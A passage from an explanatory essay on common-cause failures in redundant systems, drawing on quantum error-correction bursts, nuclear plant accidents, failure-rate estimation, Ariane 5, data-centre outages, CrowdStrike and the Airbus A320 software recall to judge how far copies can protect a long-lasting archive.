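The estimate of this floor is based on very few failures, since 20 billion cycles at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle produce only about two. The distance-29 code never failed, which the team attributed to lucky decoding during the worst bursts. The evidence comes from slightly smaller codes, which the team reconstructed from the same data. Six large bursts, about one an hour, caused every failure at distance 27 and half of those at distances 21 to 25. Each burst was concentrated in about 30 neighboring qubits and faded within about a millisecond. The earlier particle strikes had come every few seconds and lasted tens of milliseconds, so these bursts looked like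 something new. The team wrote that it did not yet understand their cause.

The new floor was four orders of magnitude below the old one, and the team credited gap engineering with overcoming the earlier strikes. The two generations of chips differed in other ways, so the checkerboard experiment is better evidence for gap engineering than this comparison. Still, better qubits alone would probably not have kept a code working through a chip-wide burst every ten seconds.

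*Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array* (Kurilovich et al., 2025) traced the remaining bursts to radiation after all. Gap engineering stops most quasiparticles from crossing the junction, but those near it still lower the qubit's frequency. *Correlated Error Bursts and QEC*, a June 2026 Google talk by Roberts, Kurilovich and colleagues, put the shift at about 1 megahertz and the recovery time at about a millisecond. The control electronics have to match the qubit's frequency. A qubit running 1 megahertz slow can fall a full cycle behind them within a microsecond, which produces phase errors. On older chips, the qubits lost their energy too quickly for anyone to see this.

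To check the connection, the team ran a repetition code on one part of a chip and tested the rest for phase errors and energy loss. The code's error bursts coincided with the phase errors. The researchers then added echo pulses, which flip each qubit so that the phase drift before the flip cancels the drift after it. With the pulses, the code's error bursts shortened to match a burst of energy loss lasting about 50 microseconds, which the talk links to "hot" quasiparticles. The 2024 experiment did not include these tests, so the idea that its six bursts had the same origin is an inference, though a well-supported one.

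On this account, radiation was the root cause of both floors, and closing one path from it to the qubits revealed a second, weaker path. The floor remained at the time of the 2026 talk, which listed traps for vibrations and for quasiparticles as further remedies.

### Errors that last from one cycle to the next

A chip can also spread redundancy over time. Some operations on encoded qubits require it to repeat the same checks for many cycles, so that correct results can outnumber a wrong one. If one fault spoils many cycles in a row, the repeated checks fail together, as neighboring qubits do when they share a fault.

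Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction*, measured this on a 105-qubit Willow chip. At first, each extra cycle roughly halved the failure rate, but after about ten, each reduced it by only about 9%. The improvement slowed because heat occasionally lifted a qubit into an energy state above the 0 and 1 that the code uses. The chip had a routine for clearing the state just above the 1, but this qubit had gone one state higher, where it stayed for around ten cycles and corrupted the checks next to it.

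The team changed the circuit so that qubits kept swapping roles and each got a full reset every two cycles. In a small patch, this lowered the failure rate at 60 cycles by two orders of magnitude, to at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, but made failure after only ten cycles about ten times more likely. The next limit came from a single radiation burst. The researchers think that running the checks for more than about 1,000 cycles would probably overcome this too, because a burst usually lasts only about a millisecond. The extra checks would continue after this shared cause of errors had passed.

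### Bursts that a code can survive

A shared cause does not always produce a floor. If it raises every qubit's chance of error without making failure certain, a large enough code can still recover the right answer. In *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts*, Tan, Pattison and colleagues (2026) used simulations to find out when such recovery is possible.

The sustainable threshold of an error-correcting code is the highest error rate it can tolerate cycle after cycle. The burst threshold is the highest rate it can tolerate briefly, if errors then return to their usual level, and it can be considerably higher. In a simple model, a burst that added 7 percentage points to the error rate lowered the sustainable threshold only from about 3% to 2.7%. In a more realistic model, with a background error rate of 0.1% and one burst a minute, a fifteenfold rise in the error rate during a burst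 less than doubled the number of qubits needed for a failure rate of 10⁻¹².

These results depend on several assumptions:

- Each burst lasts for one cycle.
- Bursts are rare enough for the code to recover from one before the next arrives.
- The higher error rate applies equally across the whole code, but individual errors remain independent of each other, both within a cycle and between cycles.
- The decoder knows when the burst happened.

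The last assumption is mild, because a sudden rise in disagreements between qubits makes a burst easy to spot. Assuming equal severity everywhere is pessimistic, since real bursts are often worse in some places than in others. The first assumption, that a burst lasts only one cycle, is optimistic for now, because bursts on Google's chips last longer than that even with echo pulses. Tan and colleagues present their model as a guide to how much further engineers need to shorten them.

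Surviving stronger bursts requires a much larger code. The table uses the paper's fitted curves for a background error rate of 0.08% and a burst that raises it to 2.5%. A logical cycle is a block of about d ordinary cycles, and the last column assumes one burst in every ten million logical cycles.

| Distance | Qubits | Failure in a normal logical cycle | Failure in a logical cycle with a burst | Average failure rate |
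|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 242 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 25 | 1,250 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.009 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 51 | 5,202 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0006 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 91 | 16,562 | practically zero | 0.000008 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The failure rate keeps falling, so there is no floor, but past distance 25 nearly all the remaining risk comes from bursts. Reaching a failure rate of 10⁻¹² takes about 13 times as many qubits as it would without them. These bursts are like the nonlethal shocks in the nuclear models, which disable each component only with some probability. A burst above the burst threshold acts more like a lethal shock, and a larger code does not protect against it.

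Even survivable bursts may eventually limit error correction. A code of distance d needs about d cycles to recover from a burst, so a large enough code would be hit again before it had recovered. Tan and colleagues expect that an infinitely large code may have no stable regime if bursts keep coming at a fixed rate. This hardly matters for practical computers, because the distance they need grows very slowly with the size of the computation.

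### How far a shared cause reaches

Gap engineering lowered the floor, but adding qubits on the same chip could not, because one burst could reach them all. Extra units can still help against a shared cause if it is unlikely to reach all of them. Tan and colleagues mention hierarchical codes, which protect against the loss of many qubits in one block of a larger code. If the blocks were on separate chips, a particle that ruined one block would usually leave the others intact. This supports Forethought's plan to scatter copies over many distant sites, at least as protection against physical damage.

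Separate blocks can still share controls. In some quantum computers made of atoms, one laser operates on many qubits at once, so a rare large error in its pulse could affect them all. Tan and colleagues knew of no dedicated search for such bursts of errors in these machines and warned that short experiments can easily miss them.

Google's surface codes show how easily an error floor can go unnoticed. The best one in the 2024 experiment, at distance 7, failed about once in 700 cycles, while the large error bursts came about once in three billion. Anyone who measured only surface codes and extended the curve would have predicted exponential improvement with no floor, and all the data would have fit that prediction. The team found the bursts by building codes with error rates low enough to reveal them and running those codes for billions of cycles. It could do this because a failed trial did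 almost no harm, whereas a locked-in order would have to find its shared causes of failure before one of them destroyed every copy.

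## Backup systems in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers have learned which weaknesses a plant's backup systems share from near misses, one disaster and decades of maintenance records, because they cannot run billions of trials. The maintenance records contain some of the best measurements of how often redundant machines fail together.

A reactor's fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6% of full power, and pumps have to carry that heat away. Plants therefore have several trains, each a separate set of pumps, valves, controls and power supplies. A train normally runs on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, the train's own diesel generator starts. Some designs need only one working train to remove the heat, and others need two.

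A typical American diesel generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000 attempts, according to Degonish (2026) in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*. If two generators failed independently, both would fail to start about 5 times in a million, so even an occasional shared cause adds more risk than coincidence does. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) note in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, an Idaho National Laboratory report, that risk studies of commercial plants have generally found common-cause failures to be a significant reason for losing safety systems.

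### Browns Ferry: cables in one room

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama held a candle to a temporary foam seal to check for air leaks, a common practice at the time. A draft drew the flame into the foam, and the fire spread to the electrical cables and burned for about seven hours. It damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling equipment and much of Unit 2's, according to *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025).

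*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how the fire started in the cable spreading room, below the control room that the two reactors shared, and burned power and control cables for both safety systems and their backups. The fire could therefore disable the pumps without reaching them.

Ordinary equipment kept Unit 1's fuel under water. *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records of near-accidents, describes the sequence. Operators shut the reactor down at 12:51 p.m. Within ten minutes it lost the electrical boards that supplied its cooling systems, and its main steam valves closed, cutting off the steam that drove the feedwater pumps. The operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure until the condensate booster pumps, part of the plant's everyday water circuit, could push water in. Around 6 p.m. the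 relief valves lost their control air and closed. The pressure rose again, and for more than three hours only the control-rod drive pumps could supply the reactor. The water level, normally 5.08 meters above the fuel, never fell below 1.22 meters above it. The operators had other options they did not need, including a pipe from Unit 2's pumps and, if that failed, river water.

A review group that the NRC set up after the Browns Ferry fire conceded that many things now seemed evident that had not been evident before (Collins, Levine and colleagues, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, 1976). The NRC's new rules required plants to keep redundant cables at least 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them, or to put a fire barrier around one set. The rules counted fire-retardant coatings, which many plants had already applied to their cables, as combustible. Owners also had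 to show that a fire in any given room would leave at least one system able to cool the core (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fire When Not Ready*). This requirement does not depend on an estimate of how often fires happen.

### Forsmark: four power units and one surge

On July 25, 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside Forsmark 1, a nuclear plant in Sweden, sent a voltage surge into the plant's electrical system. Each of the plant's four trains had an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed unit that keeps essential equipment running when the main supply is disrupted. The surge knocked out two of them, in trains A and B. Distance did not protect them because the surge travelled through the wiring.

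All four diesel generators started, but those in trains A and B could not power their equipment because connecting to it required electricity from the failed UPS units. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) adds that a faulty protective relay kept the plant from switching to its other outside power source. Installers had wired the relay in the wrong order, according to the European Nuclear Society. The control room lost many of its readings. Operators restored power to the two trains after 22 minutes and could confirm after 45 minutes that the reactor was safe.

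Each train could do half the required work, so the two that survived were just enough. The plant's safety analysis had considered a loss of outside power combined with the loss of one train, but this event disabled two.

The reason trains C and D survived is less clear. In the two units that failed, the circuit that turns battery power into alternating current shut itself off before the circuit that feeds the battery, so the battery could no longer supply the train. But an expert opinion written three weeks later at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, found that the manufacturer had not fully explained why two of the four units failed (*Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems*, 2006). A slightly different surge might have disabled all four.

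The weakness also extended beyond one plant. World Nuclear News reported in *Forsmark under scrutiny* that operators had shut down three other Swedish reactors with similar systems as a precaution. An international task group later described a wider trend of plants replacing rotating machines with electronic UPS units, which needed less maintenance but were less robust. Forsmark's engineers strengthened the UPS units and secured a direct-current supply for the diesel generators.

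### Fukushima Daiichi: the generator that did not need seawater

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had 13 diesel generators for six reactors. When an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid on March 11, 2011, the available generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the site, and all but one stopped.

Ten of the 13 generators relied on shoreline pumps for seawater cooling, and the wave disabled those pumps. Water also filled the basements that held many of the generators and much of the switchgear, the equipment that routes their power. The other three generators were air-cooled. Two of these, serving units 2 and 4, stayed above the water, but their switchgear was in a flooded basement.

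The third air-cooled generator belonged to unit 6. It stood on ground three meters higher than units 1 to 4, and its switchgear stayed dry. Unit 6's other two generators also escaped the flood, but they could not run without their seawater pumps, which the air-cooled generator did not need. Operators ran a cable from the surviving generator to unit 5, and both reactors reached cold shutdown nine days later. Their task was easier than at units 1, 2 and 3, where the fuel melted, because units 5 and 6 had been out of operation before the earthquake and gave off much less heat.

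A different cooling method was therefore necessary at unit 6 but not enough at units 2 and 4, because a backup keeps working through a shared cause of failure only if everything it depends on does too.

### Estimating the shared fraction from event records

The beta-factor model requires a value for β, the share of a component's failures that affect all copies at once. When failure records are sparse, engineers often estimate β by judgment. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, they score a design against a checklist, and the score determines β. It ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the safety action.

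American nuclear analysts can count events instead, using a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. An event enters it as a common-cause failure if redundant components in one system fail or degrade at about the same time from a single shared cause that could also have affected the others. The alpha-factor model then refines β by recording how many components each event disabled. For a group of m components,

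α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of failure events that disabled exactly k of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe it as one of the two models that nuclear risk studies mainly use. Unlike the beta-factor model, it separates an event that disables two generators out of four from one that disables all four.

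The estimate for diesel generators that fail to start shows how little data there is. Between 2006 and 2020 the records contain about 153 independent failures and one shared failure, a raw share of 0.65%. Because one event is too few to rely on, Ma and Kvarfordt combine it with earlier experience from many kinds of equipment, which counts as 0.47 shared events among about 22.9. The combined estimate for a pair of generators is

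α₂ = (1 + 0.47) / (154.4 + 22.9) ≈ 0.83%.

The 90% range is 0.09% to 2.2%. For generators that start but fail to keep running, with three shared events, the estimate is 1.4%. Both figures are near the bottom of the IEC range.

The estimated probability of a shared failure also depends on how operators test the generators. If they test both at once, each round gives one chance to find a shared fault. If they test them at different times, and check the other whenever one fails, each round gives two chances, so the same number of recorded shared failures implies about half the probability. Degonish assumes that American diesel generators are tested in this staggered way, because plant rules require a check of the other generator within 24 hours of a failure. With staggered testing, α₂ for a pair is the same as β.

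### Two, three and four generators

The table applies these estimates to Degonish's figure of 2.22 failures to start per 1,000 attempts. The third column keeps β at 0.83% for any number of generators. The last column uses Ma and Kvarfordt's alpha factors for each group size and includes combinations of shared and independent failures. For four generators, nearly all the risk comes from the term α₄ × q = 0.0012 × 0.00222.

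| Generators | All fail to start, if independent | With β = 0.83% | With alpha factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

If generators failed independently, each added one would cut the risk that all of them fail by a factor of 450. With the alpha factors, which account for common-cause failures, the third generator cuts it only about fourfold and the fourth about twofold. Four generators are about 100,000 times more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent. A plant like Forsmark, which needs two of its four trains to work, has an even higher risk, about 9 × 10⁻⁶ from failures to start.

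The alpha factors suggest that adding generators keeps reducing the risk, without a floor, but this depends heavily on an assumption. An inadequate procedure caused the single shared failure to start, which happened at a plant with two generators. To apply that event to a larger group, analysts must decide how many additional generators it would have disabled. Idaho National Laboratory assumes that each would have failed with probability one half, so the event counts as a quarter of a four-generator failure. Until 2003 the recommended probability was 0.85, which the laboratory came to regard as very conservative. Using it here would roughly double the risk for four generators.

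Degonish lists six shared diesel events from those 15 years, covering failures to start, to take up load and to keep running. Two of them disabled every generator in the group, and both groups were pairs. In the only group of five, one generator failed and the other four were slightly degraded. Six events are too few to tell whether some rare cause would disable every generator in a group, however large the group.

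These estimates also leave out much of what happened in the three accidents. The database does not count a failure as common-cause if equipment outside the component's boundary caused it, so a generator that cannot connect because its UPS has failed does not raise the generators' β. Analysts must model such dependencies separately. The records also cover one reactor at a time, while the tsunami struck six. Ma and colleagues report that the laboratory plans a limited study of failures shared between reactors on the same site. Analysts expect failures to be less strongly linked between reactors than within one in most cases.

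To last a million years, Finnveden's five-site archive would need a β of no more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The figure for diesel generators is nearly 300,000 times higher. This does not refute the proposal, because generators in one plant share much more than archives on different continents would. But the archive would have to prevent shared failures far better than the nuclear industry has after decades of trying.

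### Defenses, and evidence that they work

Plants rely on three main defenses to keep a single cause from disabling every backup train. Physical separation limits the damage from fires and floods. Using different equipment, such as generators with different cooling methods, makes it less likely that one design fault or lost supply stops everything, but it requires more kinds of spare parts and more procedures to learn. Staggered testing and maintenance protect against hidden faults and human error. If a technician services generators on different days and tests each one before starting the next, a test can reveal a mistake before the technician repeats it on every generator. Staggered tests also find existing faults sooner. If a plant tests each of two generators monthly, with the tests two weeks apart, a fault that has disabled both can stay hidden for at most two weeks instead of a month.

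Common-cause failures have become much rarer. The NRC's database recorded an average of 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020, across all the types of equipment it covers. Events that disabled every component in a group fell from 5 a year to one every two years.

Those figures are counts, so they would fall if equipment broke less often, even if β stayed the same. The general estimates that the laboratory uses as its starting point are better evidence. For groups of two, the shared fraction fell from 4.1% in 1991–2005 data to 2.05% in 1997–2015 data. For groups of three and four, the chance that a failure event disables the whole group also fell by nearly half. The two periods overlap, which probably hides part of the decline. A failure has therefore become less likely to affect several pieces of equipment together, but these figures do not show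 which defense caused the improvement.

How likely a failure is to be shared depends partly on its cause. Ma and colleagues found that failures caused by heat, debris, extreme weather or other environmental conditions were two to three times as likely to be shared as failures in general. Design failures were 40% to 80% more likely to be shared, and faults inside a single component were about half as likely. Separating backup systems and using different designs therefore address the causes most likely to produce shared failures.

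Success in preventing failures has made the remaining risk harder to measure. Ma and colleagues call the shrinking number of events one of the biggest problems for future estimates and think analysts may need a new method.

### When an extra guard makes a site less safe

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra backup can do harm, a possibility that all the models so far exclude. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear sites rushed to add guards, and experts urged Congress to support still more. Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

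A common-mode error occurs when an added backup creates a new way for the whole system to fail. Guards at a nuclear site have access and knowledge that outsiders lack, so each new guard might help the attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that each guard independently has a 10% chance of failing to stop an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor who can defeat all the others. An attack then succeeds about 10% of the time against one guard, about 0.4% against three, and about 1% against ten, with nearly all of that 1% due to traitors. In the beta-factor model, adding backups lowers the risk toward a floor, but here the risk eventually rises because each added guard increases the chance that one is a traitor.

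Sagan's second reason is social shirking. People who know that others are watching may watch less carefully, an effect that also appears in teams of AI agents. One guard who catches 90% of intruders misses 10%, while two guards who each catch 60% together miss 16%, even if their lapses are independent. The third reason is overcompensation. People who believe that backups have made a system safer may take more risks with it and so cancel the added safety.

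*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) builds these ideas into a computer simulation of a simple security system. In the simulation, adding guards could reduce security because of common-mode error. Social shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, but overcompensation alone did not make added guards reduce security. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it cannot show how often real sites have so many guards that adding another does harm.

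Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepted the mechanisms and added others, such as weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. But in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, he wrote that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. They do not show that adding guards would bring no substantial benefit, as Sagan acknowledged.

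The danger is greatest when backups can act. An extra site whose staff or software can update all the others adds one more way for an intruder or a mistake to affect every copy, while a spare archive in a locked vault can hardly harm the other archives.

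## Computers that share code and updates: Ariane 5, data centres and CrowdStrike

Keeping copies far apart does little to stop them failing together if they run identical code or take their updates from one source. Investigators have documented several such failures in detail, and storage engineers have measured how much shared causes of failure reduce the protection that spare machines provide.

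### Ariane 5: a backup that failed first

On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its first flight, broke up and exploded. It carried two inertial reference units, which sense how the rocket is pointing and moving and report this to the main computer. One unit was active. The other ran alongside it as a backup, and the main computer would switch to it if the active unit failed. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), notes that the two had identical hardware and software, and traces the loss of the rocket through the following steps:

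1. Each unit was still running a routine that aligns it before launch. The routine serves no purpose after lift-off, but its timer kept it going for about 40 seconds of flight.
2. The routine calculated a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed and tried to convert it to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large.
3. The code had no way to handle this error. The backup unit did what its specification required after any error, which was to report a failure and shut down its processor.
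4. The active unit hit the same error one data cycle later, 72 thousandths of a second at most, and also shut down.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read an error message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters loose, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The designers had reused the units from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, along with the assumption that horizontal speed would stay within a safe range. Programmers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that each of the other three was physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, and the project's partners had agreed to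 leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. Ariane 5 did not need the alignment routine, which was also carried over from Ariane 4. The routine had let launch crews restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which had happened once, in 1989.

A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Engineers had planned to include the real units in their full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992. The Lions board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that service on Ariane 4 had proved the units sound.

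The rule of shutting a unit down after any error makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, because the backup will then almost certainly be healthy. But this error came from software that both units shared, so the rule switched off what the board called "two still healthy critical units of equipment". It would have been better for the units to ignore the error and keep sending their best estimates. More backups of the same design would not have helped, because the same fault would have shut them all down (the common-cause fraction β was 1).

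### How often machines in a data center fail together

The frequency of shared failures is easier to measure in data centres than in a rocket's few guidance units, because data centres have thousands of machines and their operators keep records. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (Ford, Labelle and colleagues, 2010) studied a year of failures in tens of Google storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 storage servers. It counted failures as a single burst if each began within two minutes of the one before. Bursts of two or more servers accounted for 37% of failures. If the failures had been unrelated, only about 8% would have fallen into bursts by chance.

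The larger bursts mostly hit servers that shared equipment. Machines in the same rack can depend on one network switch or power cable, and only 3% of bursts of ten or more servers had every server in a different rack. Maintenance was another shared cause, because installing a new version of the kernel, the core of the operating system, means restarting one machine after another. Planned reboots kept servers out of service about six times as long as unplanned ones.

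The researchers then modelled the average time before all copies of a piece of data in one cluster were unavailable at once. Most such outages are temporary, so permanent loss would take longer. The table converts their results from days to years.

| Copies | If servers failed independently | With the bursts Google observed | Overestimate from assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,400 years | 400 years | 3 times |
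| 3 | 3.7 million years | 19,000 years | 200 times |
| 4 | 7.5 billion years | 380,000 years | 20,000 times |
| 5 | 25 trillion years | 6.6 million years | 4 million times |

With bursts included, the third copy multiplies the expected time by 46, the fourth by 21 and the fifth by 17. Independent copies would each multiply it by 2,000 or more, but the results still show no failure floor, probably because even a large burst hit only part of a cluster. If a burst takes down 5% of the servers, the chance that it hits every copy of a file falls about twentyfold with each copy added, which is close to the model's results. This supports Sandberg and Armstrong's argument that copies remain useful as long as a shared cause spares some of them.

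The top of that range, 6.6 million years, can hold only if events that take down a whole cluster are rarer than that, because such an event would put all five copies out of reach. One year of records from tens of clusters cannot show that they are. The model did predict the right order of magnitude for the clusters where the team compared it with measured times, which were about 5,000 years in one case and 8 million in another. But both times are far longer than the year of records, so they must have been calculated from outages across a great many files, and they cannot reflect events too rare to have happened in that year.

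Bursts also make quick repairs less useful, because a file that loses too many servers at once becomes unavailable before any repair can start. In a scheme that spreads each file over nine servers and can lose any three, shortening repairs by 10% would cut unavailability by 19% if failures were independent. With the observed bursts, shortening repairs by 90% cut unavailability by only 6%.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2005) models the same effect more simply, using two disks with identical contents. An operator checks them for hidden damage three times a year, and data is lost if the second disk fails before the operator has found and repaired the damage to the first. If the disks fail independently, the average time to data loss is 6,129 years. If one disk's failure makes the other fail ten times sooner, the average falls to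 613 years, and the chance of losing the data within 50 years rises from 0.8% to 7.8%.

The factor of ten was an assumption borrowed from earlier work. Baker and colleagues called their treatment of correlation a vast simplification and thought the true factor could be several orders of magnitude worse. Ford and colleagues objected that nobody can measure the factor or derive it from other data. The Google figures are therefore better evidence of how large the effect of correlation is, while Baker's paper is more useful for its list of what copies can share. One example is a New York data centre destroyed in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its backup across the river took over correctly but eventually could not keep running, because staff could not get through the chaos in the streets to reach it. A single encryption key is another hidden dependency, since losing it makes every copy unreadable.

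### One policy change in every region

Both studies recommended spreading copies over separate sites. In Google's model, two copies in each of two data centers lasted about 80 times as long as four copies in one, if restoring data from one center to the other took a day. But in that model, Ford and colleagues assumed that data centers fail independently.

On June 12, 2025, Google changed the policy data used by Service Control, a program that checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, the new data contained blank fields by mistake. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's databases copied the change to every region within seconds. Each region had its own copy of Service Control, and each copy read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

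Google said it had released the faulty code region by region, but that the part that failed never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google also told customers that a feature flag, which turns on new code for a few projects and regions at a time, would have exposed the problem before it reached them.

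A physical fault at the same company affected a much smaller area. In October 2026, the power supply failed at a data center in Google's London region. Google Cloud (2026) reported that workloads in that center's zone, one of several in the region, became unavailable, and it listed the incident as affecting only the London region.

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to spread, ten days to repair

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because so many of Falcon's users run critical services.

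The update contained data that Falcon uses to detect suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a feature added in February defined 21 pieces of information to compare, while the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier update allowed any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. One part of the July update required a specific value. Falcon tried to read the missing item, read memory past the end of its list, and crashed Windows because it runs inside the kernel.

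CrowdStrike had checked the update with a separate program, the Content Validator. But the validator was also designed for 21 items, so it approved a file that the code on customers' machines could not handle. Tests during development had not revealed the mismatch because they too accepted any value for the 21st item. The several layers of checking gave little protection because they relied on the same mistaken assumption as the software they were checking.

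Distance gave no protection either, because a computer in Sydney and one in Chicago received the same file through the same channel. An airline that ran Falcon on both its main servers and its backups could have lost both together. Some machines escaped because they happened to be switched off. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes, and machines that had not connected in that time were unharmed. Mac and Linux machines, which did not use the Windows update, were also unaffected.

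Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more machines but did not repair those that had already crashed. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers and other experts to help customers. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage began.

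### Staged rollout and the faults it misses

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither practice applied to the data updates, which the company designed to respond quickly to new attacks.

After the outage, CrowdStrike extended staged rollout to its data updates. Each update now goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger rings of machines. The company waits for reports at each step before going further, and withdraws the update if something goes wrong. Customers can also decide where and when to install it. If the first ring had contained 1% of the affected machines and the company had stopped there, the July update would have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

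Staging works by keeping machines different for a while, much as staggered maintenance keeps a technician from repeating one mistake on every generator at a nuclear plant. It is very effective against a fault that appears immediately, as this one did, but less effective against one that needs time or an unusual event to appear. Suppose a fault crashes each machine at random, about once in a million days of operation. Watching 10,000 machines for ten days gives 100,000 machine-days, with only about a 10% chance of seeing a crash. Missing such a fault is tolerable because the machines will fail one at a time. A fault is dangerous when its trigger affects all the machines together, such as a particular date or a new kind of data. The test group runs normally until the trigger occurs, by which time the fault is on every machine.

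CrowdStrike and Google each released flawed code in stages and saw nothing wrong, then triggered the flaw by sending data to every machine at once. Staging the data as well would probably have stopped both failures. But staging cannot prevent a failure with an outside trigger, such as Ariane 5's faster flight.

Even very rare misses add up in an order meant to last a million years. If it sent one update a month to all its sites, it would send 12 million. To keep the total risk below 1%, each update would need to have less than about a one in 1.2 billion chance of passing every stage and then destroying all the copies. No software company has a record long enough to show a failure rate close to that. Updating far less often, or making sure that no update can reach every site, would loosen the requirement.

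### The Airbus recall: one version and random errors

Shared software can also make copies more vulnerable to accidents that strike them separately. On October 30, 2025, an Airbus A320 flying as JetBlue flight 1230 suddenly lost altitude. A month later, Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a significant number of A320-family aircraft might be at risk. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributed the weakness to a software update to one of the onboard computers.

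That computer, the elevator aileron computer, helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), the agency banned software version L104 and required L103+ in its place. AeroMorning reported that neither earlier versions on the same hardware nor a newer model of the computer had the weakness. American regulators also issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace or modify every affected unit (FAA, 2026).

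Radiation has long flipped bits in aircraft computers, and a flip in one aircraft does not cause a flip in another. But the fleet shared a software version that could turn such an error into a movement of the controls. That version raised the chance of failure for every aircraft that carried it, even if the failures remained independent. A solar storm could also make the failures less independent by exposing many aircraft to more radiation at once.

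The billion-year storage calculation takes the error rate of each copy as given, but in the Airbus case an update changed how much harm an ordinary error could do. A locked-in order that installed such an update at all its sites would lose its margin of safety everywhere before any copy had failed. One incident revealed the Airbus problem, and the airlines could ground the aircraft while they fixed them.

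Leaving working software alone, as the recall might suggest doing, is safe only if the conditions it runs in also stay within the limits it was built for. Ariane 5's engineers kept old code partly because it had worked well, and it failed when the conditions changed. Forethought's stagnant civilization might keep conditions on Earth within such limits for a long time, but it could not control events such as solar storms.

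### When the same channel carries the repair

Uniform software has advantages. Engineers can concentrate their testing on one version, and the lessons of one failure apply to every copy. The Ariane board recovered both guidance units, reproduced the fault in a simulation and published its explanation within seven weeks of the crash. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported that the A320 warning affected some 6,000 aircraft. Airlines did most of the work over one weekend, and Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed modification. A fleet with dozens of different control programs would have been less exposed to this fault, but its owners would have had to find and repair many more faults separately.

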